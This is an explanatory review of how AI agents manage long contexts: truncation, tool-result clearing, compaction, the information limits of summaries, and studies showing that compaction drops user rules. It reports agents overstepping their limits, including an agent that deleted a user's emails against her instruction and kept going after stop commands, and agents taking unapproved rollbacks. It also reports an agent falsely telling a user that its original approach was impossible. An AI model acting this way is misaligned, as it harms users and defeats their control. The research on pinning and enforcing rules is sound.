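Many office tasks fall between these cases. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods that learn what to keep, uses a plain window of five as a baseline. It describes an agent that looks up its user's coworkers at step 9, has to refill an account, and pays the coworkers at step 33. By then, their records have left the window, and the agent would need extra calls to look them up again. On AppWorld, a set of 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps, the window lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 65.5% to 53.6% and Gemma-4-31B's from 53.6% to 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 completed only one task fewer, but its calls and tokens per completed task rose by 59% on average.

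A saved copy doesn't help if the agent can't access it. For example, the user's program may store the entire transcript but give the model no tool for searching it. Rereading a source can also return different text. This is usually an advantage when a file has changed, but if each test run overwrites the last log, the agent can't recover the old error message.

### Anthropic's tool-result clearing

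Anthropic offers masking as a built-in feature called tool-result clearing. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the latest three tool calls with their results, and replaces older results with a placeholder while leaving the calls visible. Developers can exempt particular tools, which makes sense for results that the agent can't fetch again. Because clearing invalidates part of the prompt cache, they can also set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time. The developer's program keeps the unedited history. Anthropic writes that old results are "no longer needed once Claude has processed them", but this is too strong as a general rule, since masking caused search agents to get some answers wrong.

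*Context engineering* (2026), by He at Anthropic, demonstrates the feature on an agent that reads eight reviews of about 41,000 tokens each and takes notes. Clearing lowered the largest context from 335,279 tokens to 173,137. The context still far exceeded the 30,000-token trigger because the harness kept the latest four results, and four reviews take up 164,000 tokens. A limit on the number of results therefore doesn't guarantee a small context. With clearing, the agent didn't reread any document, but it took seven calls instead of five and twice saved an empty note. The demonstration doesn't compare the quality of the reports produced with and without clearing.

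Anthropic launched the feature alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports the best-known figure, a 29% improvement from clearing on an internal set of search tasks. Clearing combined with a tool for saving notes improved performance by 39%. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the score without clearing, and it doesn't specify whether the 29% is a relative gain or percentage points. A rise from 40% to 51.6%, for instance, would be a relative gain of 29% but only 11.6 points, about the same as the largest gain Zhang, Xu and colleagues found. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. If agents would also have run out of context on some of the internal search tasks, part of the 29% came from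 preventing that, and a model with a larger window would gain less.

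## Replacing history with a summary

Compaction replaces the older history with a summary, which the model doing the task usually writes itself. In the ten-step debugging example, one sentence could preserve what truncation and masking lost: the configuration sets the port to 5433, db.py now uses it, and backup.py still contains 5432. But the model might omit that sentence, because by step 10 all the tests pass and the search result about backup.py may no longer look important.

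### One compaction, step by step

After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with the compaction threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. When the context reaches the threshold, the harness sends the model the history and a request to summarise it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prompts the model to state what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, which user requests and constraints should persist, and which technical decisions it made and why.

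The harness then starts a new context with the summary and whatever it keeps word for word, which varies by harness. Salle and colleagues' OpenCode setup kept only the system instructions, so the user's original request was lost unless the summary restated it. Belcak and colleagues repeated the task in every new context. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, keeps some messages from the beginning and end of the history.

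The agent works on until it reaches the threshold again, and the model writes the next summary from the previous one plus the new history. Write P for the text that never changes, Hₜ for the history since the last compaction and Rₜ for the latest steps, which stay word for word. The model produces the summary Mₜ from P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ and Rₜ, and the agent continues from

P + Mₜ + Rₜ.

A fact from H₁ can reach M₁₀ only if every summary in between preserves it. If each compaction independently had a 95% chance of preserving the fact, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions. Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

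A harness could avoid this by writing each summary from the stored original history. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a session of 800,000 tokens, one call to Claude Fable 5 to write a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most of that time comes from the assumed length of the summary, which is many times longer than those in the paper's own experiment. With a short summary, the model would still have to reread the whole history at each compaction.

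### What a summary of fixed length can hold

Suppose an agent uses a tool to toss a coin 1,000 times, and the harness then replaces the results with a 500-bit summary. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of tosses but at most 2⁵⁰⁰ possible summaries, so some different sequences must share the same summary. Two such sequences differ in at least one toss, perhaps the 412th. If the user asks for that toss, the agent has the same information in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them, however good the model or prompt is.

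How much the loss matters depends on the questions. For the number of heads, 10 bits are enough, because there are only 1,001 possible answers. For a single toss that the user picks at random afterwards, keeping the first 500 results and guessing the rest gives an error rate of 25%. In long sequences, the best possible code spreads the loss over all n tosses and brings the error rate e close to the solution of

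1 − H(e) = b/n, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For b = 500 and n = 1,000, that is 11%. Belcak and colleagues use a similar example and point out that the harness could save the tosses and let the agent look one up. The limit applies only to an agent that has nothing except its summary.

Tirmazi and colleagues model this situation as a game. A condenser reads the history and writes a message of at most B bits. An interpreter then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. In an agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

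Their first theorem connects the game to one-way communication, a problem in which Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice may send Bob one message. According to the theorem, the smallest budget B that keeps the error at or below ε is exactly the number of bits Alice needs for the same error. This holds for the average error when histories and questions follow a known distribution, and for the worst case as long as nobody chooses the question after reading the summary. The proof is short because Alice computes the same function as the condenser, and Bob computes the same function as the interpreter. The theorem mostly restates one problem as the other, but this lets researchers apply decades of known lower bounds to compaction.

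In one example, an agent lists the packages a program depends on. After a compaction, the user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The summary has to work for any list the user might bring, so it needs about as many bits as the original list of dependencies. The agent can't answer the question from a summary such as "the project uses 140 common packages".

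Truncation and masking correspond to a restricted version of the game, in which the message can contain only items from the history. A further theorem shows that this restriction can require a longer message. For example, if a catalogue has 1,024 items with 10-bit names, a summary can record which of them appear in the history using one yes-or-no bit per catalogue item, or 1,024 bits in all. A method that can only keep or delete items needs room for 10,240 bits to avoid ever making a mistake. For a catalogue of n items, the two figures are n and n log₂ n bits. The problem is artificial, though, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open which practical questions have such a gap.

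The theorems are about information, so they don't show that a language model can write or read the best possible summary. The team tested this with Anthropic's compaction service and Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model that it would later have to say whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long. Using these summaries, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions incorrectly over three runs, no better than guessing. With the addresses still in the context, it was wrong 2% of the time.

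The information limit explains only part of this. With a summary of that size, the lowest possible error rate is about 26%. A Bloom filter, a data structure for testing set membership, would have an error rate of about 32%. With eight bits per address, still only 15,000 characters by the paper's count, its error rate would be about 1%. The model instead described the collection in general terms, as a mixture of sites such as fake PayPal pages, Canadian hockey and genealogy. That summary is reasonable for a human reader but useless for these questions. An agent that could run code would do better to save the list in a file.

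### Scores on tasks that outgrow the threshold

Salle and colleagues measured how much compaction affects agents' performance on three benchmarks of long technical work. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model. The researchers used OpenCode for all the tests and ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

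| Average compactions per run | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 1.0 |
| Threshold 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Threshold 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about eight times as often at the lowest threshold as at the highest. Gemini compacted too rarely to test the effect. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed flat across thresholds. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

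GPT-5.3-Codex is the oldest of the four models and has a window of 400,000 tokens, while the other three have about a million. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with larger windows may have had more training in continuing after a compaction. The number of compactions alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions.

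At the 160,000 threshold, none of four variations on plain self-summary beat it beyond the margin of error, and some were much worse for particular models. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt GPT-5.3-Codex or Claude Opus 4.6. Letting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries had the same effect on GPT-5.4 and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the margin of error. Masking old tool outputs in addition to summarizing made little difference. Saving the old context in a file made little difference to the two newer models but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex to about 0.24.

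These results come from very few runs. The team used three of PaperBench's 20 papers, two ProgramBench programs and six PostTrainBench combinations, with two runs each, so a PaperBench score for one model at one threshold rests on about six runs. A 22-point drop would be noticeable with that few runs, but a five-point drop could easily be missed. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. The tests didn't include a condition without compaction, so they show that GPT-5.4 did about as well with 15 compactions as with two, but not that compaction is harmless.

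The tasks also favour compaction because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its work from disk. Salle and colleagues make this point in their title, and they found that the summaries often omitted the task's rules even when scores held up.

### Compacting at 12,000 tokens, or after every action

Belcak and colleagues tested much lower thresholds, down to 6,000 tokens. They compared compaction with keeping the full history, using a simple harness that lets the model run one command at a time. On two benchmarks they also tested the extreme case, in which the model takes one action, updates a written description of the current state, and starts again in a new context with only the task and that description. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

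| | Opus 4.5: full history | Opus 4.5: compacted at 12,000 | Opus 4.5: one action | GPT-5.6 Sol: full history | GPT-5.6 Sol: compacted at 12,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 82.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (300 bugs in nine programming languages) | 66.3 | 64.3 | – | 79.3 | 77.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
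| FRAMES (824 questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 81.0 | 79.6 | – | 90.2 | 87.1 | – |
| BFCLv3 (200 conversations with tool use) | 62.0 | 61.5 | – | 39.5 | 39.0 | – |
| τ²-bench (184 customer-service tasks) | 79.3 | 79.3 | – | 73.9 | 74.5 | – |

Even with one action per context, the largest loss was 3.3 points, or three tasks out of 89, and the median run never used more than about 9,000 tokens at once. Agents with larger thresholds sometimes did better than those with the full history. With compaction at 36,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 4.4 points more than with the full history. But fewer than half of those runs were long enough to trigger compaction, so some of the gain is probably chance.

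FRAMES is the exception, as compaction lowered the score at all four thresholds for both models, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Its questions require the agent to combine facts from up to fifteen articles, and it may not be clear which details in one article matter until the agent has read the next.

Smaller open models were less robust to compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, compaction at 12,000 tokens lowered the scores of five of them by between 3.6 and 49.4 points. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell the most, from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long-winded steps left little room for progress between compactions.

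Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are "not necessary" for tasks of this kind. That is nearly right for the six benchmarks and two models they tested, but these benchmarks rarely produce a long context even when the full history is kept. On the five benchmarks with reported lengths, the median full history was between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens. The longest reached 200,000 tokens, which is below the paper's 256,000-token threshold for a long context. So these experiments mainly show that an agent can do a 30,000-token task with 12,000 tokens at a time. Salle and colleagues' runs, with up to 28 compactions at 160,000 tokens, are better evidence about long tasks, though there are far fewer of them.

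A second group of experiments used long documents. The harness stored them as files that the agent could search, instead of pasting them into the context. The gains were large on BABILong, where GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 70.7% to 94.0% and Opus 4.5 from 67.1% to 92.0%. On LongBench v2, which has more natural questions about long documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.8 points and Opus 4.5 lost 0.4.

The large gains probably come in part from a baseline that couldn't read all of the text. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and some BABILong texts contain a million, so it couldn't have read them whole. GPT-5.6 Sol could have read them whole, but the paper's token counts work out to an average of only 126,000 per question. With questions spread evenly over the five lengths, the average would be close to 400,000. It looks as if the harness cut off the longer texts for both models. If so, the gains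 partly reflect the difference between searching a whole text and reading only part of it.

Compaction also fails badly on some tasks. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. This is close to the coin-toss problem, since no short summary can hold the details needed for every possible question. Belcak and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context. Their weaker claim, that an agent doesn't need its *entire* history in context to finish most tasks, is much better supported.

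### Plans that the summary adds

A summary can contain material that was never in the history, although the experiments so far treat it as a shorter copy with some parts missing. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected the compaction prompts of 29 agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. To respond, the model has to work out again where the task stands and what to do next. The agent later reads these conclusions alongside names and numbers from real tool outputs, with nothing marking which is which.

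The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on 90 AppWorld tasks with OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. Jev, the model that chooses among fixed options, judged whether a tool output or the previous summary supported each entry. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers lacked support, but 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of pending user requests did. The last figure overstates the problem because the user's own instruction didn't count as a source. Most unsupported entries were still correct (90.6%, compared with 92.2% of supported ones).

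Still, some of these entries led to failures. In one task, the user asks for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not ...". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should change the answer for meditation to no. The summary recorded the request as a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line, and the task failed in two of three runs.

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Nine of those belonged to a scenario with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by following a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted an output, and four were supported. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was a restatement that changed the meaning of the user's request, as with the habit log. In five others, the summary included an instruction to report a result that nobody had asked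 for.

The figure of 29 out of 35 doesn't quite prove that bad summaries cause most failures. Agents normally do what their summary lists as the next step, so successful runs presumably follow summary entries too, but the paper gives no figure for them. The third run with the meditation entry succeeded anyway. The 35 failures also come from only ten scenarios, and language models did the tracing.

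An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Min and Chen deleted every entry that Jev judged unsupported and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of AppWorld and OfficeBench tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| | Full history | Summary | Summary without unsupported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
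| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

On AppWorld, removing these entries recovered about 60% of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to compaction and about 40% of what MiniMax-M3 had lost. On OfficeBench, the gains were five and two tasks out of 95, respectively. Pruning once would not have been enough, because the model generated new unsupported decisions and to-dos each time it wrote a summary. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary, yet each new summary contained about four.

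Deleting entries is safe here because the user's instruction stays in the context. In one AppWorld task, pruning removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs. In a long conversation, where later requests may exist only in the summary, pruning could delete those requests.

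### Less stable behaviour after a compaction

Min and Chen report tasks solved in all three runs because compaction makes agents less predictable as well as less successful. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using MiniMax-M3 on 147 AppWorld tasks. As the context limit shrank, the gap widened between the share of tasks solved in at least one of two runs and the share solved in both. The agent became inconsistent on some tasks it had solved reliably.

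Deleting the oldest turns (truncation) worked as well as summaries, or slightly better, at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the smallest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where they scored 72.8% and truncation scored 42.2%. AppWorld suits truncation because the agent can look up almost anything again in the simulated apps. For the same reason, missing facts can't fully explain the harm from summaries.

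The researchers therefore took runs that had reached their last step and sampled ten next actions for each of three versions of the history. With a 2,000-token limit, the agent ended the task 44.6% of the time with a summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with truncation. A list of recent actions apparently shows more clearly that the work is done than a description of progress and plans does.

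The researchers also measured how much the model's choice of next action differed from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the latest stretch of history stayed word for word, 0.233 when the model folded it into the summary, and 0.289 when the researchers left it out. The summary therefore preserved only about 40% of the effect of keeping the recent steps word for word.

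In a third experiment, the agent continued from 590 compaction points, sometimes with the summary and sometimes with the text the summary had replaced. With the summary, about 11 more of every 100 first actions ran into an error, and the agent repeated tool calls more often from the second action on. The agent probably tries to continue, finds that it lacks something, and goes back to look for it, which takes extra steps even when the task succeeds.

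A better prompt can prevent much of this. Min and colleagues had MiniMax-M3 rewrite OpenClaw's compaction prompt after comparing summaries that led to more of these problems with summaries that led to fewer. With a context limit of about 4,000 tokens, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate on 168 other tasks from 71.4% to 77.1%, against 85.7% with the full history. The same prompt raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history. Since rewording one prompt can make a difference of 38 points, it is risky to judge compaction by any single implementation. The same caution applies to Salle and colleagues' finding that nothing beat plain self-summary, because they didn't vary the prompt's wording.

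Both AppWorld studies used contexts far smaller than a deployed agent would have. In Min and Chen's experiments, even the full history of a GPT-5.6 Luna run peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average. Such small limits cause several compactions within a short task. This makes the failures easier to study but provides little evidence of how often those failures occur at 200,000 tokens.

### One decision, lost and kept

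A summary can also cause an agent to abandon a plan even when no single action fails. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found an example in a coding session with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. The user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal came with stray line breaks, and asked for an extension that would fix it. The agent found a way to do that and settled on it. After the harness compacted the context for the first time, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

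The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. The first was the standard summary of Pi, the session's coding harness. The second, an extension called pi-vcc, shortens the record by fixed rules. The third, which Woolford and Suzuki wrote, keeps all the user's messages and all the agent's visible text word for word, reduces each tool call to a short label, and lets the agent search the old session. With the third method, the agent stuck to its plan about twice as often as with either of the others. Without any compaction, it stuck to the plan in all 15 runs.

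The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the model that writes the summary. That explains part of the loss, and it fits the drop in GPT-5.4's PaperBench score when Salle and colleagues removed reasoning before the summary. But the third method still did significantly better when the researchers blocked its access to the old reasoning, so the missing reasoning can't explain the whole loss. The agent's visible remarks and sequence of actions seem to have been enough for it to recognise what it had been planning. A test with GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer commercial model, gave the same ranking.

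This evidence comes from one decision in one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had gone wrong there, so the size of the advantage can't be generalised. They were also testing their own method against its competitors. But the case shows a kind of damage that benchmark scores would probably miss. The agent still had its files and its task, and it delivered a working solution. Only someone who had read the part of the session before compaction would know that it had already found a better one.

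## Instructions and prohibitions that disappear

In that session, the agent lost one of its own decisions, but compaction can also remove the user's instructions and prohibitions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. According to Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

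This is one user's diagnosis, and it is probably incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Yue sent those commands during the deletions, so the earlier compaction can't explain why the agent ignored them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes Yue as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but may have missed one.

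### Why rules are easier to lose than progress

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. Removing it leaves the task the same but makes different behaviour acceptable. This may be why models leave such instructions out of summaries. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions.

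If a summary leaves out the agent's progress, the work is still on disk, but an instruction such as "don't touch the backup folder" may exist only in the conversation. Losing that instruction also produces no error. An agent that has lost a port number can't connect, so it looks the number up again, but a prohibited command still runs normally and gives the agent no sign that it has forgotten an instruction.

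### How many rules go missing

The ProgramBench tasks come with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the user's first message, which this harness doesn't keep. Salle and colleagues found that, on average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to record constraints that should persist.

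On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 and never omitted all three. Claude also compacted much less often, so the averages for later compactions probably come mostly from the two models that omit more rules. The rise from one missing rule to two therefore overstates how fast any single model loses rules.

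In 44 recorded coding sessions with real users, a model identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model acting as judge. The loss was 6.2% for feature requirements (what to build), 35.9% for process instructions (how to work, such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% for scope exclusions (what to leave alone).

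Wang and colleagues report far worse retention, with the compaction methods they tested keeping only 17% of side constraints. They inserted each constraint once, usually at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material, and used mostly smaller open models to write the summaries. A real user's constraints usually concern the work in progress, which makes them more relevant to a summary. Even so, when the researchers used constraints already in real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. Most methods did better when the constraint came late, close to the request for a summary. Labelling the constraint as important or repeating it also helped somewhat.

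Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested repeated compression on the standing instructions of 20 coding agents from public repositories. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress the instructions to half their length with Claude Code's compaction command, then compress each result again. After one round, 53% of the safety rules were left, and after five, 10%, even though the prompt asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word.

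Halving the text five times leaves about 3% of it, so most of the rules had to go unless they were very short. A summary in a working agent doesn't normally shrink by half each time, and a harness that reloads the instruction file after each compaction would avoid this loss. The study is better evidence that asking a model to keep every rule doesn't work than of how quickly agents lose rules in practice.

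### Whether agents then break the rules

Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke a rule more often after a summary had omitted it. For ProgramBench, they looked at each rule after each compaction and excluded runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. For the coding sessions, they counted only constraints that became relevant again.

| Violations | Rule missing from the summary | Rule in the summary |
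|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, all three rules | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| – no internet | 23 of 1,309 (1.8%) | 3 of 351 (0.9%) |
| Coding sessions, all constraints | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |
| – process instructions | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| – scope exclusions | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |

Violations were more common overall when the rule was missing, but the difference was not statistically significant in either setting, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropped rules cause violations. Some violations clearly have another cause. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule, 10 did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

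The effect is much larger in controlled experiments. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in sessions that state a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then move on to other work and finally ask for something the rule forbids. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after the context was compacted into a summary, 30% of runs did. Violations occurred in 38% of the 315 runs whose summary had dropped the rule and in none of the 90 whose summary had kept it.

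Runs in which the rule survives could differ in other ways, so Chen also edited the summary directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, though these two figures come from only 15 runs each.

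Compaction raised violations by 50 points for ordinary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or an approved cloud region, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Preferences specific to a user or company are therefore most at risk, because the model has no reason to follow them once the instruction is gone.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, compared three versions of the context in simulated office and server work. In one task, the agent may prepare to roll a faulty service back to an earlier version but must wait for the release owner's approval before doing it. The tool for doing it is available, and time is short. Across five models and four such tasks, with 100 runs for each version, the results were:

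| What the agent sees | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Compacted history that keeps the constraints | 0% |
| Compacted history that omits them | 87% |

Shortening the history did no harm here as long as the constraints stayed in. The researchers removed the constraints on purpose and chose four tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87% rate is not an estimate of how often compaction causes violations. Over all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate was 62% without the constraints and still 0% with them. Keeping the constraints does not always prevent violations, however. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents that could still see the constraints took a forbidden action in 9% of the runs where one was available, compared with 55% when the constraints were missing.

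These rates are so much higher than Salle and colleagues' partly because the tests make the forbidden action a more obvious next step, which is when losing a rule does the most damage. Chen's final message directly requests the forbidden action, and without any rule the models carried it out 47% of the time. Ying and colleagues present the forbidden action as a quick way to finish an urgent job. In ProgramBench, the agent has to think of downloading the original program on its own, and it usually doesn't.

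In Yue's case, the instruction was lost. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with the open model gpt-oss-120b, telling it to suggest deletions but not to act yet. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a short message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction.

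### Prohibitions in long conversations without compaction

Keeping the full history guarantees that a rule is present, but not that the model follows it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but keep following requirements. In the test, an agent investigates a server fault and reads a policy file at turn 2. The file contains three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Several turns later, the user asks for a long report.

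Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it followed the rule against bullet points less often when the report came later. Although the rule was still in its context, the model avoided bullet points in 73% of runs when the report came at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

The evidence for the general claim is weaker than this example suggests. Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules, and most of the decline comes from the rule about bullet points. Mistral also became less likely to follow the ban on code blocks, with compliance falling from 100% to 53%, but it followed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of runs at every depth. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 put the required tag at the end of its response in less than half of the runs at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. All eight rules were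 about formatting, so it is unclear whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but the agent could also be copying its own earlier responses. Copying a response with bullet points would break the prohibition again, whereas copying one with an incident number would still meet the requirement. Sinha and colleagues found the same copying of earlier mistakes with running totals. Gamage accepts that the prohibition experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

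Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions regularly, about every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral. None of the experimental conditions tested this, but it would make sense under either explanation and uses few tokens.

### Pinning the rules

A harness can also keep rules out of the summarising step altogether. It copies them into a separate list C and adds that list word for word after every compaction, so that the agent continues from

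P + Mₜ + C + Rₜ,

with the fixed text P, the summary Mₜ and the latest steps Rₜ as before. This is called pinning. However many compactions follow, a rule in C can't fade.

In Chen's tests of ordinary compaction, pinning brought violations down to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious. With pinned rules, they completed 99% of requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. On the company rules, pinning the relevant rule among 15 others worked just as well. But the tests covered only the easy case, where every session had a clearly worded rule that the harness could quote.

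In practice something has to find the rules first. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages and copy any side constraint to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. (The test offered two possible answers, so 54% is close to guessing.)

*The Compaction Cliff* goes further and sorts every line of an agent's instructions into one of five types. Constraints and procedures are kept word for word, while facts, preferences and past events are shortened. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that this method kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds of compression. That result is partly circular, because they counted only the rules that their classifier had labelled as safety rules, and the method keeps exactly those word for word. The compressed texts may also not have been comparable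 in length. The method kept only 80% of the rules when it compressed the text to 10% in one step, so it is unlikely to have kept 96% if each of the five rounds had fully halved the text, leaving about 3%.

The tests of the classifier are more informative. They used 50 safety rules written in four grammatical forms. When a rule was a command, such as "never prescribe penicillin", GPT-5.4-mini always recognised it as a constraint. When it was a statement, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", the model recognised it 62% of the time, and a search for words like "never" and "must not" found none of the statements. Asking the model instead whether some action could become unsafe if the line were missing raised its figure to 90%. About half the safety sentences in a sample of US drug labels are plain statements, so a harness that pins only commands would miss many medical safety rules.

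Shortening an agent's history can remove constraints even when nothing is rewritten. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, keeping only the latest five turns preserved none of the constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from their work and from the success of masking that rewriting the history causes constraint loss and shortening it does not, which doesn't quite follow. Masking is safer because it leaves the user's messages alone, but a rule that the agent read in a file would still disappear.

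Other text in the context can also lead an agent to break a rule that is still there. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of the original sessions, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A pinned "don't act yet" would then conflict with the task described in the summary. Where possible, enforcing the rule in software, for example by making a folder read-only or holding deletions until the user confirms them, is more reliable than any wording.

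### Rules that conflict, expire or arrive late

Suppose the harness has pinned "don't change the database schema", and the user later asks for a feature that needs a new column. The user may have changed their mind or may have forgotten the rule, and the pinned text doesn't help the agent decide which. Deciding is even harder when one person sets the rules and another gives the tasks. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell from the text alone who has the authority to lift a rule, so changes to pinned rules should reach the harness through a separate channel.

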